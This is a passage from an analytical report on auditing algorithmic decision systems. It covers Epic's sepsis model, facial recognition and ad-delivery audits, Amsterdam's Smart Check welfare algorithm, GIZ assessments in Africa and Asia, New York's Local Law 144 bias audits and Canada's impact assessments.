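In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model that each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 visits at four American health systems. They set the threshold at each health system so that the model detected 60% of sepsis cases.

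| | Original version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Precision at 60% detection | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version was better at every site, but 74% to 87% of its alerts were still false. The threshold needed to detect 60% of cases ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that used another hospital's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

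The 60% detection rate also excludes some patients. Epic advises ignoring scores from the first hour when there is no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who already had sepsis by then. These patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan, and counting them as undetected would lower the detection rate there to about 42%. Staff may well have recognised many of them without software, but a hospital should know that the model did not cover them.

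The 2021 study may have encouraged Epic to improve its model, since the new version addresses several of the criticisms, but the study's poor results did not end use of the original. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the improved version.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* found that Epic's other models also scored lower in outside tests than in Epic's own figures. According to TechTarget, the review covered 22 studies at 34 sites, and the sepsis model averaged 0.65.

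An audit at one hospital is also weak evidence of how a system will perform at another. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The audit of Robot Laura covered one hospital out of 40 sites, so its results may not hold at the others. None of these studies shows whether alerts save lives, which would require comparing what happened to patients with and without alerts.

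### Auditing from outside

Auditors who were not commissioned to examine a system have to find their own means of access. Some test a commercial service as its customers would, and others reconstruct a system from public documents, collect evidence from the people it affects, or go to court.

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru took the first approach in *Gender Shades* (2018). They tested gender classification services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The services misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

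In a follow-up, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested whether naming the companies had made a difference. They found that all three had released new versions within seven months, and that their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

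The follow-up audit is some of the best evidence that an audit can change a product, because it includes companies that the first audit did not name. It is not conclusive, since the three companies named in the first audit might have improved anyway, and they knew what kind of photographs the auditors would use. Improvement was also uneven, and IBM's service still misclassified about 17% of darker-skinned women.

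Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe three academic audits in India that reused the method on Indian faces and voices. Services that did well on Western benchmarks did much worse on these faces and voices. The audits tested commercial products rather than particular government uses, so they cannot show how many people wrong matches have harmed.

The campaign group Global Witness tested Facebook by placing job adverts without asking it to target men or women. In France, women made up 93% of the people who saw an advert for preschool teachers and 6% of those who saw one for mechanics. Napolitano reports that two equality bodies later found Facebook's delivery of job adverts discriminatory, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights in February 2025 and France's equalities regulator in October.

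Meta, which owns Facebook, rejected the French ruling, arguing that its software is designed to reach the people most interested in an advert, much as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine instead of a gardening one. The comparison is weak for jobs. Anyone can pick up a sports magazine, but a woman who would like to be a mechanic can't know which adverts Facebook did not show her. If the software learns from past clicks, it will also tend to repeat existing divisions in the job market.

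The test showed that the adverts reached very different audiences, but an outside test of this kind cannot show exactly why. The software may have predicted that few women would click, or other advertisers may have been paying more to reach women that day. Someone trying to fix the problem would need to know the cause, and only Meta has the records that would identify it.

Government systems are harder to test from outside because nobody can open an account and try them. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. According to *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), the interior ministry declined requests for an audit, so Eticas worked with victims and published an external one, which found that the system underestimated risk. Victims can describe failures missing from official records, but the women who come forward may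 not be typical, so their accounts cannot give the system's overall error rate.

Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires examined a system in Salta, Argentina, that predicted teenage pregnancy. They could reverse-engineer it only because its methodology was published, and they found contaminated training data and bias in the database.

A court can order access to a system when its owner would refuse it. Two civil-society groups, ODIA and CELS, brought a constitutional challenge against a facial recognition system in Buenos Aires that officials could legally use only to find fugitives. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that court-ordered examinations found searches for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and that a court declared the system unconstitutional in 2022. An accuracy test could not have found these searches, because the software might have matched every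 face correctly while officials searched for people they had no right to look for.

### How few audits reach the public

Galdon Clavell and Magaard looked for published second- and third-party audits and assessments of working systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than 20 from the past decade, and only 10 to 15 under their strictest definition. In Latin America alone, researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms. The search found no fully published audit of a working system in Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

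The exact number depends on what counts as an audit, and a search may miss reports in local languages. Eticas also sells audits, so it would benefit if governments and funders ordered more of them. But finding another 20 reports would not close the gap.

Some audits remain private. Eticas has done three in Latin America that meet its own definition, and only the one on Robot Laura is public. The other two covered child welfare and a national system for matching job seekers to vacancies, the latter using records of more than 25,000 people. Galdon Clavell and Magaard consider the child-welfare audit, which its clients withheld, the more alarming of the two they compare. If clients are more willing to publish good news, the public record will make systems in use look better than they are.

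Medicine had a similar problem with unreported trials. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a study of large, publicly funded heart trials. Before researchers had to register trials in advance, 57% of the trials reported a positive result, compared with 8% afterwards. Other things also changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop, but the drop suggests how misleading a record can be when people choose what to report after seeing the results.

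One proposal is for funders to require independent evaluation and a contract, signed before the findings are known, that guarantees publication. Because a few development banks and foundations pay for many of these systems, such a rule could take effect faster than a new law.

Governments have good reasons to keep parts of an audit private, but not all of it. Children's records are sensitive, and publishing every detail of a fraud detector could help people evade it. The ministry responsible for the child-welfare model could still have published, without identifying any child, what the model predicts, how many cases it misses, how many of its alerts are false, and which groups of children it scores even though its training data included no one like them.

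## Case reports from Amsterdam, Africa and Asia

Few deployers let outsiders see how they tested a system and why they dropped it. Amsterdam did with Smart Check, a program that screened welfare applications. In 2023 the city gave journalists its code and documents, and it later ran the journalists' own tests on applicants' confidential data. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, from the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, explains those tests. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which Lighthouse Reports produced with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, gives the fullest account of the people involved.

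### What Smart Check was for

Caseworkers in Amsterdam review every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, and an investigation may delay the applicant's money.

The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworkers' first screening. It wanted to conduct fewer investigations and find real errors in more of them. It projected that the program would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. Officials also wanted to avoid another national scandal. An earlier government algorithm had helped to wrongly accuse nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

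Smart Check used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. It chose an *explainable boosting machine*, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff could see what had raised a particular score. The model recommended investigation for any application that scored above 0.56.

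The model flagged applications, but employees decided who got benefits. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision.

The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. The city admitted that labelling a case "worth investigating" was partly subjective, so the model could learn the caseworkers' prejudices. More than half of the training cases had that label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A model trained on such data is likely to overestimate how many cases are worth investigating.

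### The first bias tests

To test for bias, the city had to choose a measure of fairness. Lighthouse Reports gives four for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
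| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

That is a reasonable aim, but the measure doesn't quite match it. It divides the number of wrong flags by the number of people in the group, including those whose applications did need investigating. Going by the figures, such people made up 47% of the Dutch applicants in the data and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants. If the city had brought the non-Dutch figure down to 13.7%, the model would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong, compared with 26% of the Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong.

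The city ran the model on real applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality about 30% more often than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

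The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few deployers do. The caseworkers showed the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Without this comparison, officials might have assumed that keeping the human process was the fair option.

### Reweighting the training data

The city tried to repair the model by *reweighting*, which makes some training cases count more than others. Suppose the data has 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and investigators found problems with 40 of the Western applicants and 60 of the non-Western ones. If each Western problem case counts as 1.25 cases and each non-Western one as 0.83, both groups have a weighted total of 50 problem cases. The two weights are swapped for cases without problems. This should make the model rely less on inputs that correlate with nationality.

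On the same past applications, the reweighted model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. In internal tests it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed a closer look.

The repair had side effects. Full-time parents who had done nothing wrong were already more likely to be flagged than other applicants, and reweighting widened the gap. The city missed this because its bias analysis did not look at whether applicants had children. The proportion of flags that were wrong also came to differ more between the groups, as expected when base rates are unequal.

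### Advice and objections

The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project. Staff also completed several assessments, including one on data protection and one on human rights.

The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates, represented the people Smart Check would screen. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and met with it twice more. Its comments led the city to use fewer inputs and to drop age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so the algorithm was disproportionate.

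The council sent its letter two months before the city's team first ran the bias tests, so its objection was not based on the results, and better results could not have answered it. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts the council would ever have agreed, because its members were so afraid of another scandal.

The council's argument about proportionality has a weakness, because caseworkers already screened every application for the same small number of frauds. The city could reply that Smart Check would make this screening less intrusive, but that would be true only if the program worked better than the caseworkers, which nobody had yet shown.

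### The live pilot

In a 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model. The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, and from April to July according to the Algorithm Register. The model flagged more people than the city had intended, it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and the direction of its bias had changed.

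| | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, past applications | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, past applications | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women |

In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. Lighthouse Reports gives no margin of error for this figure, which matters because the pilot was small. If the model had wrongly flagged 44 of 800 women and 36 of 800 men, for example, the rate for women would be 22% higher, but the difference of eight people could easily be due to chance.

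The pilot produced too many flags, probably because the threshold of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants, who had far fewer problems than the people in the training data. Raising it would have reduced the number of investigations. Lighthouse Reports found no such simple explanation for the change in bias. The staff who judged whether a flag was correct may have had their own biases, since the pattern in the pilot matches the earlier one among caseworkers.

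According to Lighthouse Reports, the city could not test this properly because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, leaving no parallel human decisions to check for bias. According to the Pulitzer Center story, however, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. If so, the city could have compared the two sets of decisions, but neither account includes such a comparison.

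De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say that the program did not discriminate. He and others wanted about 12 more months to improve it, but Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for the city's social policy, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. Groot Wassink later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

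The journalists' analysis also has limits. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so city staff ran the tests and sent back totals. The staff could not exactly reproduce some of their own earlier results. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of manipulation, and the totals largely agree with the city's internal reports.

Residents have had less help learning what happened. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still gives the findings from before the pilot, that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and outperforms staff.

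### Did the assessment work?

One view is that it did, because the city tested a flawed program on a limited number of people, found the flaws and stopped. Rotterdam's officials, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that they had never run code to test whether their welfare algorithm flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. The city suspended the algorithm only after journalists investigated.

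The contrast suggests that testing matters, but it can't show what Amsterdam would have done without its tests. A city worried enough to test an algorithm thoroughly may also be quicker to drop one. One well-documented case also can't show how often assessments stop bad systems. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says Amsterdam was so open partly because it was confident it had built a fair system. Less confident cities may be less willing to share their records.

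Amsterdam's case is much better evidence of how a bias correction can fail. The reweighted model passed its tests on past applications and then did badly on new ones. This is enough to show that a successful correction on old data is not a sufficient reason to launch a model.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, thinks the assessment missed the main problem. He said the city had used "all the tools in the responsible-AI tool kit" on a fundamentally bad idea. He questions whether a government may use data on people's past behaviour to judge what they will do next. He also warned that equal treatment of migrants overall could hide unfairness to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular neighbourhoods.

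Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, has a related complaint about who made the decisions. Council members learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, after years of work, and nobody asked them to vote on it. She thinks questions such as what kind of profiling is justified are political and ethical, and can't be settled with a checklist.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, is uneasy about the decision to stop. The city went back to relying on caseworkers, whose decisions it had found to be biased in its own analysis. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. By the time the story appeared in June 2025, the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process.

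These views can be reconciled. The tests were useful within their limits, and stopping was reasonable because the program risked discrimination and had brought no benefit. But the city should have decided whether to score applicants before it spent years working out how. That discussion would have needed few resources, and the Participation Council had already started it. Berkers is right that ending the pilot did not help the women whom caseworkers wrongly flagged. The city could still help them by regularly testing caseworkers' decisions, which doesn't require an algorithm.

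De Zwart suggests using the technology instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. A mistake might then mean an unnecessary letter instead of an unnecessary investigation. Such a program could still overlook some groups, but its errors would do much less harm.

### What benefit recipients think

The Participation Council's distrust was not unusual. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes three surveys of more than 3,200 people in the US and the UK. Participants chose between waiting longer, such as eight weeks, for a human decision and getting a faster AI decision with a 5% to 30% higher risk of wrongful rejection. Many would accept slightly less accuracy for a shorter wait, but benefit recipients were considerably more reluctant to let AI decide.

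People who did not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients would trust AI, even when the researchers offered them money for accurate guesses. Recipients were better at judging the views of everyone else. An official who has never claimed benefits is therefore likely to misjudge how claimants will react, even with a good reason to get it right.

Telling participants that they could appeal to a human raised their trust only slightly. In the UK, many preferred human caseworkers even if AI was equally fast and accurate. Appeals are still worth having because they can correct mistakes, but a city shouldn't expect them to win over people who object to the system itself.

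These surveys used hypothetical choices in which the AI decided who got benefits, whereas Smart Check only chose whom to investigate. Dutch recipients might also answer differently. The surveys are therefore better evidence that officials need to ask recipients for their views than evidence of what recipients in Amsterdam would say.

### Thirteen assessments in Africa and Asia

The assessments that Eticas carried out with GIZ between 2022 and 2026 were much smaller than Amsterdam's. GIZ's *Five FAIR Forward Products for replication* (2026) puts a small assessment at 18 to 20 hours of work over a few weeks. It counts more than 16 uses of the method, while Galdon Clavell and Magaard list thirteen:

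- Five were chatbots or advice services, covering business policy in Ghana, local weather and government services in Kenya, public audit reports in Uganda, and farming in Kenya and Bihar.
- Six analysed images or other data to find buildings that need electricity in Uganda, cashew disease in Ghana, carbon-rich forests in India, coffee yields in Uganda, landslides in Rwanda and crop types in Telangana.
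- The other two were a collection of Kenyan-language data and a project with coastal communities in Indonesia.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that the assessors found material risks in every system, which shows that a few hours of questions can reveal problems a team has missed. The finding can't be used to estimate how common serious problems are in AI projects generally, because all thirteen teams had GIZ's support and were willing to take part. Assessors looking for risks will also find something to recommend in almost any project, and here the assessors themselves judged which risks were material.

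### Coffee yields in Uganda

Croppie, the coffee project in GIZ's guide, estimates a tree's yield from a photograph and then calculates the yield of the whole plot. Dubey, Salvi and colleagues (2026) report in *FAIR Forward Impact Report and Replication Kit* that about 359 farmers contributed more than 1,121 photographs.

According to GIZ, besides the privacy risk to farmers, the assessors found that the data might represent women poorly, because men dominate coffee farming, and that the yield estimates needed to be more accurate. The assessors recommended collecting more varied data, hiding farmers' identities and improving the model, including its handling of unusual photographs.

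They also suggested resampling or reweighting the data to balance men and women. These techniques are easy to try early, but Amsterdam's experience is a good reason to check the results on new farms. If women's farms differ from men's in ways the photographs do not capture, giving more weight to a few women's photographs won't supply the missing information.

The assessors' question about unequal access to credit has since become more important. Dubey and colleagues report that the Croppie team is exploring whether farmers can use the tool's estimates to get loans and insurance. An estimate that is too low could then prevent a farmer from getting a loan as well as spoil her plans for the harvest. Dubey and colleagues say how many farmers supplied photographs but not how many were women, so readers can't tell whether the team closed the first gap.

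In BMZ's *AI in coffee*, a farmer named Herbert Katongole says that Croppie's estimates and tips helped him control pests and diseases. This is some evidence that the tool is useful, but one farmer's account can't show how often it is. Better evidence may come from a one-year evaluation of Croppie, for which a team led by Göttingen University has won $150,000, according to yumda's *Can AI improve farmers' resilience to climate change?* (2026). The team will study whether the tool makes farmers more resilient to climate change, which is a separate question from whether the developers followed the assessors' advice.

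### Landslide warnings in Rwanda

Landslides are Rwanda's deadliest kind of disaster. The assessors of a landslide warning system worried that its historical records were unrepresentative. They recommended adding data on population and construction so the risk maps would reflect changes in where people live.

The reasoning is sound, because landslides on a steep slope where nobody lived may have gone unrecorded if they hurt no one. If a family then builds a house there, a model could predict every recorded landslide correctly and still fail to map the family as being in danger.

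But an updated map saves lives only if someone acts on it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out that the state must be able to warn a village and then protect the people there. Someone also has to keep adding new houses to the data after the project's funding ends. GIZ admits in *Lessons Learned* (2026) that several of its public-sector AI projects had no sound plan for operation and maintenance. In one, the supplier kept the application running for free for a while, but the application then shut down in a disorderly way.

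Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not say whether the Rwandan team added the population and construction data. If the team did, officials could compare the old and new maps and count the households that only the new map shows to be at risk.

### Farming advice in Kenya and Bihar

The assessors found gaps mainly in how people ran the farm-advice platform. The team had no incident plan, it was unclear who was responsible for wrong advice, and the governance documents lagged well behind the technology. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe these problems but not the specific recommendations or the team's response.

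The platform appears to belong to the programme behind the five farm chatbots. Dubey and colleagues say the programme has reached more than 40,000 farmers since 2024, and they report high satisfaction in early surveys. One farmer they quote says that the answers are instant and that her crops have improved, which she takes to show that the information is reliable. She may well be right about her own crops, but she can't know whether the service has a plan to warn thousands of other farmers if it recommends a wrong dose.

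As a simple follow-up, an assessor could report a made-up dangerous answer to each organisation involved and see whether anyone corrects it, warns the farmers who received it and accepts responsibility for losses. Assessors would learn much more about the missing plan from this test than from another satisfaction survey.

### Whether anyone checked

The published accounts of all three projects describe what the assessors found but do not show that anyone later checked whether the teams had fixed the problems. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that the assessments helped teams take concrete action, but give no example of a recommendation that a team carried out. Some teams may have done everything the assessors asked, but they might have made the same changes without an assessment, since a team building a coffee model would want more accurate estimates anyway.

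GIZ's measures of success don't fill this gap. One indicator is that 10 of 15 new projects follow guidelines to minimise bias. A project could meet this standard even if its data still included very few women.

In some projects, GIZ offered an assessment only after the system was built, while in others the assessment was part of development from the start. GIZ found the second approach "much more effective", because a team can't easily fix a system designed for large farms once it discovers that most users have small ones. This is plausible, but it is GIZ's impression, not a measured comparison. The projects that accepted an early assessment may also have had more time or more interest in the subject.

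GIZ now recommends compulsory assessments from the start of large AI projects. Amsterdam's experience suggests that starting early is not enough. Its staff tested early but discovered only in a live pilot that their repair had failed. A compulsory assessment should therefore include a check after launch.

The GIZ product guide allows four to six hours for writing recommendations and reporting, with follow-up only "if required". Making follow-up standard would add little work, because each recommendation is already supposed to name a person and a due date. An assessor could phone that person on the due date, ask to see the change and publish the answer.

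## What legally required assessments have produced

GIZ's assessments were voluntary, so the teams it assessed could ignore the recommendations. New York City requires employers to get an audit before they use certain hiring software, and Canada's federal government requires departments to assess their automated decision systems. Both requirements have been in force long enough to produce a public record, but it contains fewer assessments than expected given how widely such software is used, and many leave out what an applicant or claimant would most want to know.

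### What a New York bias audit must calculate

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that screens people for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has conducted a *bias audit* of it within the past year. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects and the selection-rate ratio, which the city calls the *impact ratio*. The calculation covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations such as Asian women. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must publish the results, including the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city that it uses the tool and what characteristics the tool assesses.

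The city's rules include a hypothetical tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In the example, 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. This is far below the usual warning level of 0.8, but the employer could publish the figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". Other laws still prohibit discrimination, and the department, which enforces Local Law 144, refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

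A low ratio can result from small numbers rather than bias. In another of the city's examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, giving a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids some of these unreliable figures but gives the smallest groups the least scrutiny.

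### What the calculation leaves out

The required calculation doesn't cover age, disability or pregnancy. Like any selection-rate ratio, it also ignores who is qualified for the job.

For tools that give scores, the median can be a poor substitute for the employer's real threshold. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The published ratio of the women's rate to the men's would be 0.92, and the employer could publish it without ever calculating the ratio for the applicants it interviews. If it interviews only the 20 highest-scoring applicants, and 14 of them are men, that ratio is 0.43.

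The data may also come mostly from other companies. Employers that use the same tool can share an audit if each contributes its own records, though an employer using the tool for the first time doesn't have to contribute any. If there are too few records, the auditor can use *test data*, meaning any data that doesn't come from real use of the tool. The department has set no requirements for test data, to leave room for good practice to develop, and it doesn't approve auditors.

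Local Law 144 takes its race and sex categories from the federal workforce report that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has just voted to stop requiring. The city may have to write the categories into its own law. If employers respond by collecting less data on applicants' race and sex, auditors will have less data to analyze, because the city doesn't let them infer either one.

### Employers decide whether the law applies

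The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the tool's score and a recruiter's rating equal weight therefore doesn't need an audit, but would need one if it gave the score slightly more weight. Applicants can't see the weights, so they can't check whether an audit is required.

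In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or 5%, and notices from 13, or 3%. The missing reports don't prove that the other employers were breaking the law, because some may not have used automated hiring tools, or may have decided that theirs were outside the law. Others may have emailed their notices to applicants or put their audits where the students didn't find them. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*, because outsiders can only count the employers that visibly comply.

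An employer with a bad result may also be better off financially not publishing it and risking the fine. A fine of $1,500 a day comes to at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. Publishing a low ratio could help someone bring such a lawsuit, and no federal rule protects an employer that publishes one because the city requires it.

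This could make the published results look better than the tools in use. In the 13 different reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. Each report contained about 30 ratios, so the remaining 4% averages roughly one low ratio per report.

### What 116 audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every bias audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report found that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap does not show how many companies broke it.

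At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. Employers were therefore publishing some unflattering results, which counts in the law's favour. But with so many small groups in each audit, some low ratios would occur by chance.

The quality of the data is a more serious problem. About 75% of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data, while the source was unclear in the rest. In some audits, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results don't show how the tool treats applicants. In addition, 54% of the audits included a ratio above 1, which should not be possible because the city's formula divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate.

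Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits, and these gaps can change an audit's result. In the city's example, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, so the selection rate for Black applicants is 0.84 times the rate for white applicants. The tool also assessed 250 people whose race or sex is unknown. If all 250 were Black, the ratio would be 0.51 if the tool rejected them all and 1.27 if it selected them all.

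Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that gave the number of unknown applicants. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8, though they accept that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the rest, the figure was 28%, which still makes a published ratio of 0.84 much less reassuring.

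Some companies still made broad claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor stated whether tools had "passed", even when it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no report in which that auditor had failed a tool.

Tracking a tool over time was also hard. Gerchick and colleagues found matching 2024 reports for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers posted the new audit at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier results. This would remove the public evidence that a biased tool had been repaired, and could also let an employer hide that its tool had become worse.

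### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

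Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these included problems with data, methods and auditors' independence. They also explain that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit. The comparison therefore can't show how many other employers should have published one and didn't, but it is good evidence that the department's checks were weak.

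The department relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to 311, the city's public helpline, never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer instead. Even with a well-run helpline, the department would have had difficulty finding these employers through complaints, because applicants can't easily complain about software they don't know an employer is using.

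The department replied that it had limited resources, which is fair, since a small team can't inspect every employer in New York. It also said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this argument is weak because the department would have received little evidence through a helpline that misdirected most of the test calls.

The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and sometimes ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to investigate why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about, or to fully investigate the potential problems the auditors identified.

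These refusals probably matter more than the promises. Wright and colleagues thought the department had no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it. If the Comptroller is right, the city could check more employers without changing the law. DLA Piper advises employers, and Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI, sells bias audits, so both firms have a commercial reason to tell clients that tougher enforcement is coming.

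### Canada's published assessments

Canada's duty applies to government departments rather than employers, and it has produced few published assessments. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* counted 18 under the 2019 directive, and the World Privacy Forum counted 22 by August 2024.

The government's AI register, launched in November 2025, lists 409 systems. The duty to assess covers only systems that make or help make administrative decisions, so the register doesn't show that departments failed to assess nearly 400 systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that 86% of the registered systems are for internal use. Many are translation tools, chatbots for staff or programs still in development. If the register marked which systems need an assessment and linked to each assessment, anyone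 could count the missing ones.

The published assessments vary in quality. A Canadian official admitted this in the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* but said they had improved. Nearly half of the assessments covered the department responsible for immigration.

The form is part of the problem. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), which examines the assessment of Canada's system for sorting visa applications, notes that only nine of the form's 65 questions about risk ask for a long written answer. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) describes a completed assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews. The assessment contained little about why the tool might cause harm and gave only the general type of training data. A department can therefore answer every question honestly and still leave readers unable to judge the risk. When detail is missing, it is difficult to tell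 whether the department withheld it or the form left no room for it.

One claims-handling system got the lowest impact level. Das and colleagues quote its purpose as finding employment insurance cases where a recalculation "will not result in any change". If the program is wrong, a claimant could miss a recalculation that would have given her more money, although a low rating seems reasonable for a program that saves staff from pointless work. The Government of Canada assessment allows decisions at this level without direct human involvement. The department has to publish only a general explanation of common results, from which the claimant couldn't learn that the program had made a mistake in her case.

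The register has similar gaps. Das and colleagues found that its entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret a system's output or what they do when the output is wrong. Many entries don't mention uncertainty, and 24.4% don't specify what data the system uses. They studied only what departments wrote, so some departments may have good training that the register doesn't record.

Canada has corrected some weaknesses in its rules. The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* found that the rules did not require departments to publish anything about completed peer reviews or make clear when they had to release an assessment. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), amendments in 2023 required departments to publish both the assessment and the peer review's findings before launching a system. At the two highest impact levels,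 a person must also make the final decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires departments to review and update published assessments on a schedule.

Publishing an assessment before launch is an improvement because outsiders can object while the design can still change. But it doesn't help much if the published form contains only yes/no answers.

### Europe postpones its duty and Colorado drops one

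The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment has no record to examine yet because the requirement does not apply until 2 December 2027. It was due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that year delayed it. It will cover public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use high-risk AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Ordinary private employers that use hiring software will not have to do an assessment, though other parts of the AI Act will apply to them.

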